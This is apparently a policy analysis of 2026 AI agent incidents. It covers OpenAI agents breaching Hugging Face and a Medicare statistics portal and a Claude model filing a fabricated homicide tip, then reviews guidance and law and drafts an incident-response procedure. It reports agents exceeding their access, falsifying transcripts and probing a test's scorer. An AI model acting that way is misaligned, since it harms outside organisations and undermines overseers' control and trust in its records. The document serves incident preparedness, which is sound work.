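Even so, the copy may be incomplete or false. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and believes it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much of the board but can't rule it out.

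Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 recorded events. When its staff tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should test beforehand whether its provider's safeguards will allow the work, since a refusal during an incident would mean negotiating with another outside party.

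SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, concludes from the confusing records at Hugging Face that rebuilding machines from clean copies is better than trying to reconstruct the attack. Rebuilding is a good way to get a service running again, but it does not show whose data the agents took, so an investigation is still needed when other people may need a warning.

Victims may also need the developer's records to understand what happened. Hugging Face concluded in a later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. It could only infer this from what the agents did in its systems. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

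### The Medicare statistics portal

Hugging Face found the agents itself, but the victim of a June 2026 incident in Australia might never have discovered what happened. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

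Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. Other accounts say 18 June because they use the United States date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

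OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until 2:12 pm the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Part of that delay occurred because OpenAI had not confirmed that anyone responsible had read the email, and the rest because the agency handled it slowly.

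Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough."

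Kwon also said that OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, and that it had learned it was better to inform them even with partial information. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. That makes the delay harder to defend, because as far as anyone knows, only OpenAI could have warned the agency, and other intruders could have used the same weakness in the meantime.

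OpenAI had some reason for caution, because incomplete reports can mislead, as the helicopter reading at Three Mile Island did. But the remedy was to state what was missing. In August, OpenAI could accurately have written, "One of our agents entered your statistics portal on 18 June. We do not yet know what it copied."

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. At that scale, a developer cannot work out from scratch whom to contact each time.

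### Contractors and a false murder tip

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations while working in or with another company's test environment. Anadolu Agency reported that these incidents went back to April and that the tests had been misconfigured. Evaluations run with Irregular, an outside contractor, affected several laboratories.

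Notifying the victim is harder when a contractor is involved, because the contractor may hold the logs while the developer controls the model, and each may assume the other will call. Their contract should say which of them calls. Working out how much of the time between April and the July disclosure was due to late detection, and how much to late notice, would require the dates when Anthropic found each intrusion and told each organisation.

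Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form there, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report as saying that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive". The instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

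The wording therefore contributed to this incident. The model fabricated a witness without being asked, but sending the tip broke no explicit ban on using forms. A line such as "Do not submit any form" would have been clearer than a list of forbidden purposes.

The police said their website had flagged the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. According to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), the police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the testing process and told the police on 7 October. The police and Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October.

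Most accounts, including those that quote the police, date the tip to 18 July. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) says 28 July, probably by mistake.

### Late detection and late notice

The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection and reporting were delayed for different reasons. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report, separates the two delays, and the same can be done for the other two incidents.

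| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | 11 to 13 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| **Developer discovers it** | 20 July | By 12 August | 28 September |
| **Developer notifies the affected party** | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| **Public disclosure** | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 9 October |
| **Days from event to discovery** | 9 | Up to 54 | 72 |
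| **Days from discovery to notice** | 0 | At least 29 | 9 |

The Medicare figures are limits because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If OpenAI knew earlier, the delay before the notice was longer.

Late detection accounts for most of the delay in all three cases. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on 12 August, the agency would still have heard almost eight weeks after the breach. A notification rule can't shorten the delay before detection. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and it sells the models, but a day's warning would have been enough to pause the tests.

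Late notice is easier to fix because it requires only a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it, not new technology. OpenAI called Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, partly because it needed Hugging Face to cancel them. It did not need similar help in Australia, where the first call would have brought mainly criticism. A procedure should set the same deadline in both situations because the system's owner needs the warning either way.

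The harm from delay also varied. In Philadelphia, the nine-day delay made little practical difference because the message was in a spam folder. If the false tip had reached detectives, it could have led them to question an innocent person, and Anthropic could not have judged that risk without asking the police what had happened to the tip. According to Anderson, in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies its models had affected. This may have taken up some of the nine days.

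### Gaps in the public record

These dates show what the companies did but little about what their procedures required. OpenAI's report mentions an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan but only outlines it, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff who let the test continue on 27 June followed a rule, misread one or had none. OpenAI now promises to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and coordinate notices to affected parties. This suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in July, though a company may also rewrite rules that worked adequately.

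METR's investigation does not settle the matter. OpenAI set the period METR could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July, but METR says it began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security company, also checked key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

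Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay is plausible, but he gave it after the event to a committee that was already critical. It doesn't show who decided to wait, or whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for an earlier call. Hugging Face's account has a smaller gap. The company doesn't say whether weekend staffing slowed its response, though it may have, since the attack spread over a weekend and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

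## What laws, guidance and company policies require in an AI incident

On 16 October 2026, a week after the false Philadelphia tip became public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance for incidents of this kind. The NSA lists the document among its advisories as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

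The agencies set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. A developer could build an emergency procedure from these practices but would have to add most of the details a crew needs during an incident.

### The ten practices as a procedure

Under the agencies' definition, an AI control incident involves "uninstructed" actions and can breach the operator's implicit limits as well as explicit ones. The National Law Review lists some of their examples, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The word "implicit" matters for the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic had not told its model to stay away from forms, but plainly didn't want it to invent a witness. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or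 imminent risk of one.

The table compares the practices with the parts of a procedure for an irreversible step.

| Part | What the agencies ask for | What the developer still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or suffer tampering | How much activity, and how long an outage |
| Order | Stop the affected agents, keep the evidence, revoke credentials, rebuild, test, restart | What to save before each step that destroys something |
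| Decision-maker | Senior leadership accepts the risk before a start or restart | Who may act at night, and who that person's deputy is |
| Outside parties | Notify those whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, and meet legal duties to report | Whom to call, by when, and whether anyone must be consulted first |
| No-reply rule | Automatic shutdown, which does not wait for staff to answer | What to do when an outside party does not answer |

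The Vanguard USA lists the shutdown triggers. It sensibly includes a failed monitor, which covers the situation at Davis-Besse, where the crew could not tell whether they had reached the trigger. Another trigger, "unintended activity", is much vaguer. Agents probably do small unintended things often, and if each one stops a test, staff will soon look for ways round the rule. A developer could instead name specific events, such as an agent reaching any address outside its approved list.

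The agencies recommend stopping the affected agents automatically and, depending on severity, suspending training or tests of similar agents while developers strengthen the safeguards, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue after an alert. With an automatic shutdown, they would have had to justify restarting it, which is harder to do casually than letting it run.

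A developer's procedure should put pausing the agents and saving their memory in one step. The practice on evidence comes before the one on shutdown, which could be read to mean that copying comes first, but that order would be a mistake with agents that work as fast as those in July. The procedure should also distinguish a pause from a termination, which may wipe the memory.

The agencies want developers to keep model weights, checkpoints, test environments and logs to the extent that an investigation needs them. In practice, this rules out deleting weights as an early response. Developers should also keep records of actions that the agent attempted but the controls rejected, since these may show what it was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them. This is a reasonable precaution after July, since METR found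 that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

Keeping all of this material can conflict with a company's privacy duties and its schedules for deleting data. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these before an incident happens. It also advises running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protection for what the company writes. A cautious lawyer might then hold back material that a victim needs, although the agencies ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victim's responders. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping its record of events separate from its legal analysis, so that it can share the record immediately.

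The restart instructions come closest to a proper hold point. Before agents run again, developers should rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should repair or report any weakness the agent used, and record who accepted the remaining risk. They should test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

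When OpenAI restarted on 7 July, the new controls might well have passed a replay of the earlier intrusion, but the agents still had impossible tasks. Besides running a replay, a developer should therefore ask what made the agents look for a way out and test whether they still look for one.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies add the condition that the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect, which has no real equivalent in a reactor. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it entering a forbidden system, the model may learn either to stay out or to avoid the monitor, and the alerts would stop in both cases.

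Although the practices are voluntary, the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If that happens, the vague parts will matter more, because a court could ask what a competent company would have treated as "unintended activity". Australian judges similarly spent years considering what "predicted" meant in a dam manual.

### Victims outside the intended audience

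Hugging Face, Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were not training or testing the agents that reached them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the practices leave organisations like these exposed. Its author is an executive at the security company Mitiga and has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need help, but his examples are still worth considering.

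He counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. He counts over 80 incidents in total. These figures don't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how many runs went normally. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Whether the developer notifies them matters more to victims than how often incidents happen.

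The developer has to notify the victim while the victim still has its own records. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, which would leave an organisation with a 90-day policy six days to save its evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent used only to reach another target. This request covers the right people, but developers still need a deadline for notifying them.

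Late notice can also allow an incident to continue. The agencies' instruction to revoke credentials covers only those "under the organization's control", so a customer may have to cancel a key that an agent has taken, and may not know to do so. Calling the customer is therefore part of stopping the agent, although the practices list notification in the final group, under reporting. The National Law Review says the reporting practices apply throughout an incident, and a developer's procedure should list this call with the shutdown steps.

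Another criticism concerns the word "uninstructed". The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent obeys as an instruction. They also exclude models with a hidden weakness that someone built in deliberately. Lebanon24 relays an objection by an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, in a sponsored article. He argues that during an incident, responders often don't know why an agent acted.

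He is right about the timing, and symptom-based procedures for reactors deal with the same problem. The shutdown triggers in the practices mostly avoid it too, because an agent outside its limits looks the same whether or not an attacker sent it there. The cause matters later, when someone has to file a report or fix the weakness. A developer should therefore keep "uninstructed" out of its shutdown trigger.

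Other guidance covers some of what is missing. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, describes advice from five countries that organisations deploying agents should introduce them gradually and keep people accountable for them. According to Biometric Update, NIST's October design principles for agents' digital identities call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Both are useful to a company that runs agents, but not much help to a police force that receives a false tip through a web form. In that situation, the police and the developer mostly need each other's telephone numbers.

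### Revising the general incident guidance

The practices build on NIST's general guidance for computer security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025). NIST plans to adapt this guidance for AI. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

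Part B would matter more for events like the Philadelphia tip. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems, so a responder following a guide to cybersecurity incidents might have concluded that no response was needed. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

The plans follow a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants pointed out that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services. Responders may instead have to revoke the agent's permissions wherever it has them. Participants also called for contracts that specify who gives notice of an incident and what each supplier must do. Such terms could have helped with the misconfigured tests in which Claude models reached real companies.

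### Reporting deadlines in law

The law also requires some developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but sets a shorter deadline. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

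| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state office |
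| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | The AI Office |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The AI Office |

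The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is also reportable. Without such harm, an incident is reportable only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

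Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so a duty to report it would depend on the deception clause, and a lawyer could argue either side. The agents falsified some transcripts and worked around their isolation, but they did so during a test of their hacking ability, and the extra risk of catastrophe is hard to measure. The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip fit the definition even less well. The EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches looks like a better match for the July incident, although the EU's rules may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own tests.

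The reports covered by the deadlines in the table go to a state, an EU office or an authority that can deal with immediate danger, so meeting those deadlines does not guarantee that anyone tells the victim. Services Australia could have remained unaware of its breach while OpenAI complied with all three sets of rules. Privacy laws and contracts may impose a duty to tell the victim, but a developer's procedure should include doing so without waiting for a lawyer to confirm that the duty applies.

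The Vanguard USA describes a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Reporting afterwards and coordinating beforehand

A company can report an action properly and still have failed to discuss it with someone beforehand. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting from response. Reporting happens after an incident, within a set period, and usually goes only from a company to an authority. Response happens in real time and involves the affected parties. The Forum, which leading AI developers founded, warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

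If a developer wanted to cut off a model that a hospital group uses to sort emergency calls, SB 53 would not require it to warn the hospitals first. The developer might have a very good reason to act at once, but ten minutes' notice could let the hospitals switch to their manual system. Whether they get that notice depends on the contract or on whoever is on duty.

The Forum, whose members would have to meet reporting deadlines, also warns against making them too short for a thorough analysis. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in Australia. Existing rules address this concern. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and the EU code asks for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

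It is less clear whom a developer should call for help during an incident. Under the practices, developers are invited to share information voluntarily with a NIST centre described in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is a good place to send lessons from an incident, but its listed tasks, which include tests, standards and research with industry, do not include running an emergency response. Companies also have to report certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA and may need the police. Before an incident, a developer should decide which of them to call and check that somebody answers at night.

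### Company frameworks and the word "may"

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This gives a company a reason to promise little, because it can be penalized for breaking a firm commitment.

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows the effect of cautious wording, although the company wrote it before SB 53 became law. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, it "may" notify the police or other agencies "if we determine it is warranted". It also "may" temporarily shut down a system if it decides that keeping the system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

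The threshold for the shutdown is already very high. Once xAI has concluded that running a system makes a catastrophe materially more likely, without justification, there is little reason left to keep it running, yet the word "may" leaves the company free to do so. The clause also doesn't specify who decides or by when. An employee who found such a threat at 3 am would learn from the framework only that xAI is allowed to act, which was already clear.

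Some of this freedom is useful, because a public framework can't list every incident, and a company that promised to call the police about every threat would send them too many false alarms. But xAI could keep its discretion over minor cases and still commit to specific actions in the worst ones, with a rule such as "If a running system puts lives at immediate risk, the duty safety officer shuts it down and calls the emergency services."

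OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 deals better with who decides. An internal safety group advises, and the company's leadership decides. Leadership can also act without the group's advice, so a slow committee cannot block an urgent step. In effect, this is a rule for what to do when people inside the company don't reply. But the framework mainly concerns whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release, and it leaves incident handling to other documents.

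Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers outside parties in more detail. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities. "Aims to" is firmer than "may", but it does not create a duty. The trigger also depends on a finding about what the model can do, which a company normally makes through planned tests, so an agent breaking into a statistics portal on a Friday night might not meet it.

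All three companies may have more detailed procedures that they keep private. They have some reason to, since an agent or an attacker could exploit a published list of alarm thresholds. But a developer could publish whom it will notify and how quickly while keeping the details of its monitors secret, just as a town near a reactor can read when the plant will call it without learning how the control room is secured.

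### Powers to order a shutdown

If a company can choose whether to act, a government may want the power to compel it, because a developer can lose a great deal by stopping a profitable system, while other people bear much of the harm if it continues. During the Piper Alpha fire, managers on neighbouring platforms kept pumping even though they were free to stop production. A developer may also underestimate the danger because it trusts its own model.

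SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. Each developer would also have had to decide under what conditions it would do so and describe those conditions in advance.

The EU's AI Act gives a public body more control. The European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. This process suits a model that is causing harm over weeks, but is a poor fit for an agent that spreads within hours. Withdrawing a model from the market also does not by itself stop the developer from running it internally, and the July agents were running internally.

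One objection to emergency powers is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. "Necessary and appropriate" can cover almost anything, but responders may not know until after the event whether a precise threshold, such as an amount of damage, was reached. Drafters could use conditions that responders can observe. For shutdown, the October practices use agents outside their isolation, a monitor that no longer works, or a developer that can't say what its agents are doing. These conditions would also need limits, or a brief monitoring fault could justify closing a company.

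A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that responders who cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take into account, as appropriate, any disruption that a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure. That is sensible, but a developer would not have time during an emergency to find out which hospitals use its model, so it would need to keep an up-to-date list beforehand.

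This objection is much weaker for tests and training runs. Pausing ExploitGym would have delayed OpenAI's work somewhat without affecting its customers. A law could therefore let officials quickly order a pause of internal agents on fairly modest evidence. It could require stronger grounds, or at least a warning, before an official cuts off a model that the public relies on. It should also treat deletion separately, since a pause can protect people while a court or an independent expert considers whether anything more drastic is needed.

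The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power. Officials might use a supposed emergency to punish a company that had criticised them, or to silence a service before an election. A secret order would be especially hard to challenge. But if a judge had to approve the order first, the approval could come too late for the emergency.

An emergency order could take effect immediately and expire after, say, 48 hours unless a court extends it. The official who issues it would have to name the system, the action and the danger, and give written reasons. A company that disagreed would have to pause before challenging the order. This is fair only while the action can be reversed, so it could not cover an order to erase a model's weights.

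Legal power to order an action also doesn't ensure that anyone can carry it out. When Japan's industry minister ordered the venting of Unit 1, workers still had to be able to open the valves. An official who orders a developer to stop its agents will likewise depend on the developer knowing where they are running, and in July OpenAI at first overlooked a checkpoint that was still in use.

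## A worked procedure for a high-consequence AI incident

The October 2026 guidance leaves most details of an emergency procedure to each developer, and the companies' public frameworks include few of them. Researchers began proposing parts of such a procedure before the 2026 incidents. They support most of their proposals with arguments, and only a few exercises come close to testing them.

### What researchers have proposed

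In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, looked at situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. A year after most large developers had begun publishing safety frameworks, and a year before the attack on Hugging Face, they found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

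Incident response playbooks for AI were still unfinished in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked these playbooks third among the most cost-effective things to develop. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the contractor involved in some of the 2026 incidents, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations.

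Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches responses to severity. The framework develops a classification in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and covers only the worst cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It has three classes of response:

- Class 0 measures affect one data centre at most, for example by isolating a system or triggering an automatic kill switch.
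- Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure that others use, such as groups of computers or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, and accept catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

Responders would move up a class roughly when the incident's damage reaches the damage the response would cause. The July attack would be Class 0, if it met the definition at all, because OpenAI could stop its own agents.

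In this framework, the response also depends on the cause of the incident. If AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee them, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because relaxing a measure earlier could undo their progress.

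Nobody has tested this framework. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that the framework doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from deliberate resistance. This omission is serious because a crew that has to choose its response by cause has the same problem reactor operators had before Three Mile Island.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents, though only on paper. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked most reliably for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. Harm that builds up over many small interactions was harder to classify.

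Some of Gomez and colleagues' triggers need no proof of harm. An incident escalates at once if a model's weights leave the developer's systems or the developer loses control of a model, much as a country must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. They think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. But the one incident they chose to represent loss of control rated only "alert". Someone applying the rule therefore still has to judge whether a developer has lost control, and Gomez and colleagues made that judgement using their own criteria, with no emergency under way.

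Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases a proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before publishing anything, a developer would have to write a case for why its model did not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours to a government agency, which could then coordinate an emergency response. Ortega supports the proposal with the analogy to those fields and one imagined phishing attack. The analogy shows that the stakes may be similar, but it doesn't show that the same rules would work for AI. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the July agents.

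Exercises give a little evidence of how people behave. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second of two exercises tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The exercises were mainly about sharing information. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players acting as policymakers faced a foreign influence campaign that led to attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. That scenario is quite different from a runaway test, but the players' difficulty is a reason not to make urgent steps wait for a committee.

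### The draft

The procedure below is new and combines the accident findings with the proposals above. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it. It covers one scenario, in which a developer finds its agents using another company's systems during a test. All times and quantities are illustrative.

**Agents in another company's systems**

Purpose: stop the agents, and give the other company what it needs to protect itself.

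The duty officer is in charge. If the duty officer does not answer within 5 minutes, the deputy takes over. The liaison makes the outside calls. A question from an executive or an official is not an order to stop. The company will not discipline anyone who acts reasonably under this procedure.

IF, at any time, an agent is still running after step 2 OR a copy of the model's weights may have left the developer's systems, THEN start the company-wide emergency plan and keep making the calls in steps 7 and 9.

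1. WHEN any of these happens, suspend every agent in the test (the command also saves the agents' memory):
   - an agent connects to an address outside the approved list
   - an agent uses a credential that the developer did not issue for the test
   - an outsider reports activity that may come from the test
   - the monitor sends no data for 2 minutes.
2. Disconnect the test from every network.
3. Copy the logs, messages and files to storage that no agent can reach.
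4. Lock a copy of the model's weights in restricted storage.
5. IF a live service uses a credential that the agents could read, THEN test a replacement.
6. Revoke every developer credential that the agents could read.

   WARNING: Programs that the agents left on the other company's machines may still be running.

7. WHEN records show that an agent logged in to another company's system, ran a command there, copied data from it or submitted a form to it, telephone that company with the message below.
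8. WAIT UNTIL the company agrees to the exact action before entering, changing or deleting anything on its systems.
9. Telephone the government contact.
10. WAIT UNTIL all of these are true before erasing anything:
    - a second person has opened the copies
    - the company has said what it needs and has received it
    - the head of safety has approved the erasure in writing.
11. WAIT UNTIL all of these are true before restarting:
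    - the monitors, network blocks and suspend command work
    - the new controls catch a replay of the incident
    - staff have changed whatever led the agents to leave the test
    - someone at the company has repeated the message back
    - the head of safety has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

Steps 3 to 9 run in parallel. Do not delay step 7 to finish steps 3 to 6.

The liaison fills in this message and asks the person who answers to repeat it back:

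- our name, and a published number on which you can call us back
- what the agents did, on which of your systems, and at what time in UTC
- which of these facts come from logs and which are guesses
- which of your credentials the agents have, identified by name only
- whether they may have left anything running
- what we have stopped, and what we do not yet know
- what we ask of you: cancel those credentials, and keep your logs beyond the usual deletion date
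- when we will call again.

The table completes the procedure. Its deadlines run from the trigger in step 1 unless it gives another starting point.

| Step | Trigger | Decider | Outside party | Duty | Deadline | No-reply rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend | Any of four events | Software, or anyone on shift | None | None | 1 minute | Go to step 2 |
| 2. Disconnect | Step 1 | Anyone on shift | None | None | 3 minutes | Unplug the connection by hand |
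| 3–4. Preserve | Step 2 | Duty officer | None | None | 2 hours | Deputy decides |
| 5–6. Revoke | Agents could read a credential | Duty officer | Customers of a live service | Notify | 4 hours | Go ahead |
| 7. Warn the company | Records show access or a submitted form | Duty officer | Affected company | Notify | 30 minutes after identifying it | Call its hosting company, and retry every 30 minutes |
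| 8. Act on its systems | Agents left something there | Affected company | Affected company | Obtain consent | Before any action | Stay out, and ask the host to act under its own powers |
| 9. Tell government | Same as step 7 | Duty officer | Government contact | Notify | 4 hours after identifying the company, or at once if lives are at risk | Go ahead, and try a second number |
| 10. Erase | Someone asks to erase | Head of safety | Affected company | Consult | None | Keep everything, and review every 30 days |
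| 11. Restart | Someone asks to restart | Head of safety | Affected company | Notify | None | Stay stopped until the government contact takes over the search |

### Why the steps look like this

The four triggers are events a computer can record, because the Davis-Besse crew missed a trigger their gauge could not show. One trigger is a monitor that stops reporting, so a failed instrument stops the test. No trigger requires anyone to know why the agent acted, which follows the change reactor operators made after Three Mile Island. The agencies also suggest that developers add decoys no agent has a reason to touch, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

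The procedure lets anyone on shift suspend the agents because the manager of a platform near Piper Alpha telephoned his superiors when he already had the power to stop production. It gives the duty officer one deputy and a five-minute limit because it was unclear which of two people commanded the Deepwater Horizon. It includes the sentence about questions because TEPCO's head office treated a prime minister's doubts as a veto.

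The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides these roles differently. In its sample table, the incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, but consults the legal department before taking it offline. Legal is also accountable for external communications. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table, and they should for this scenario, because staff can stop a test without waiting for a lawyer, and lawyers can approve the blank message form months in advance.

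Staff store the copies where agents can't reach them because some of the July agents reused keys that earlier agents had left behind. Staff test a replacement credential first because the crew at Fukushima Unit 3 shut down one pump before checking that they could use another. The calls start while staff are still copying files because TEPCO began work on its compressor only after its preferred method had failed.

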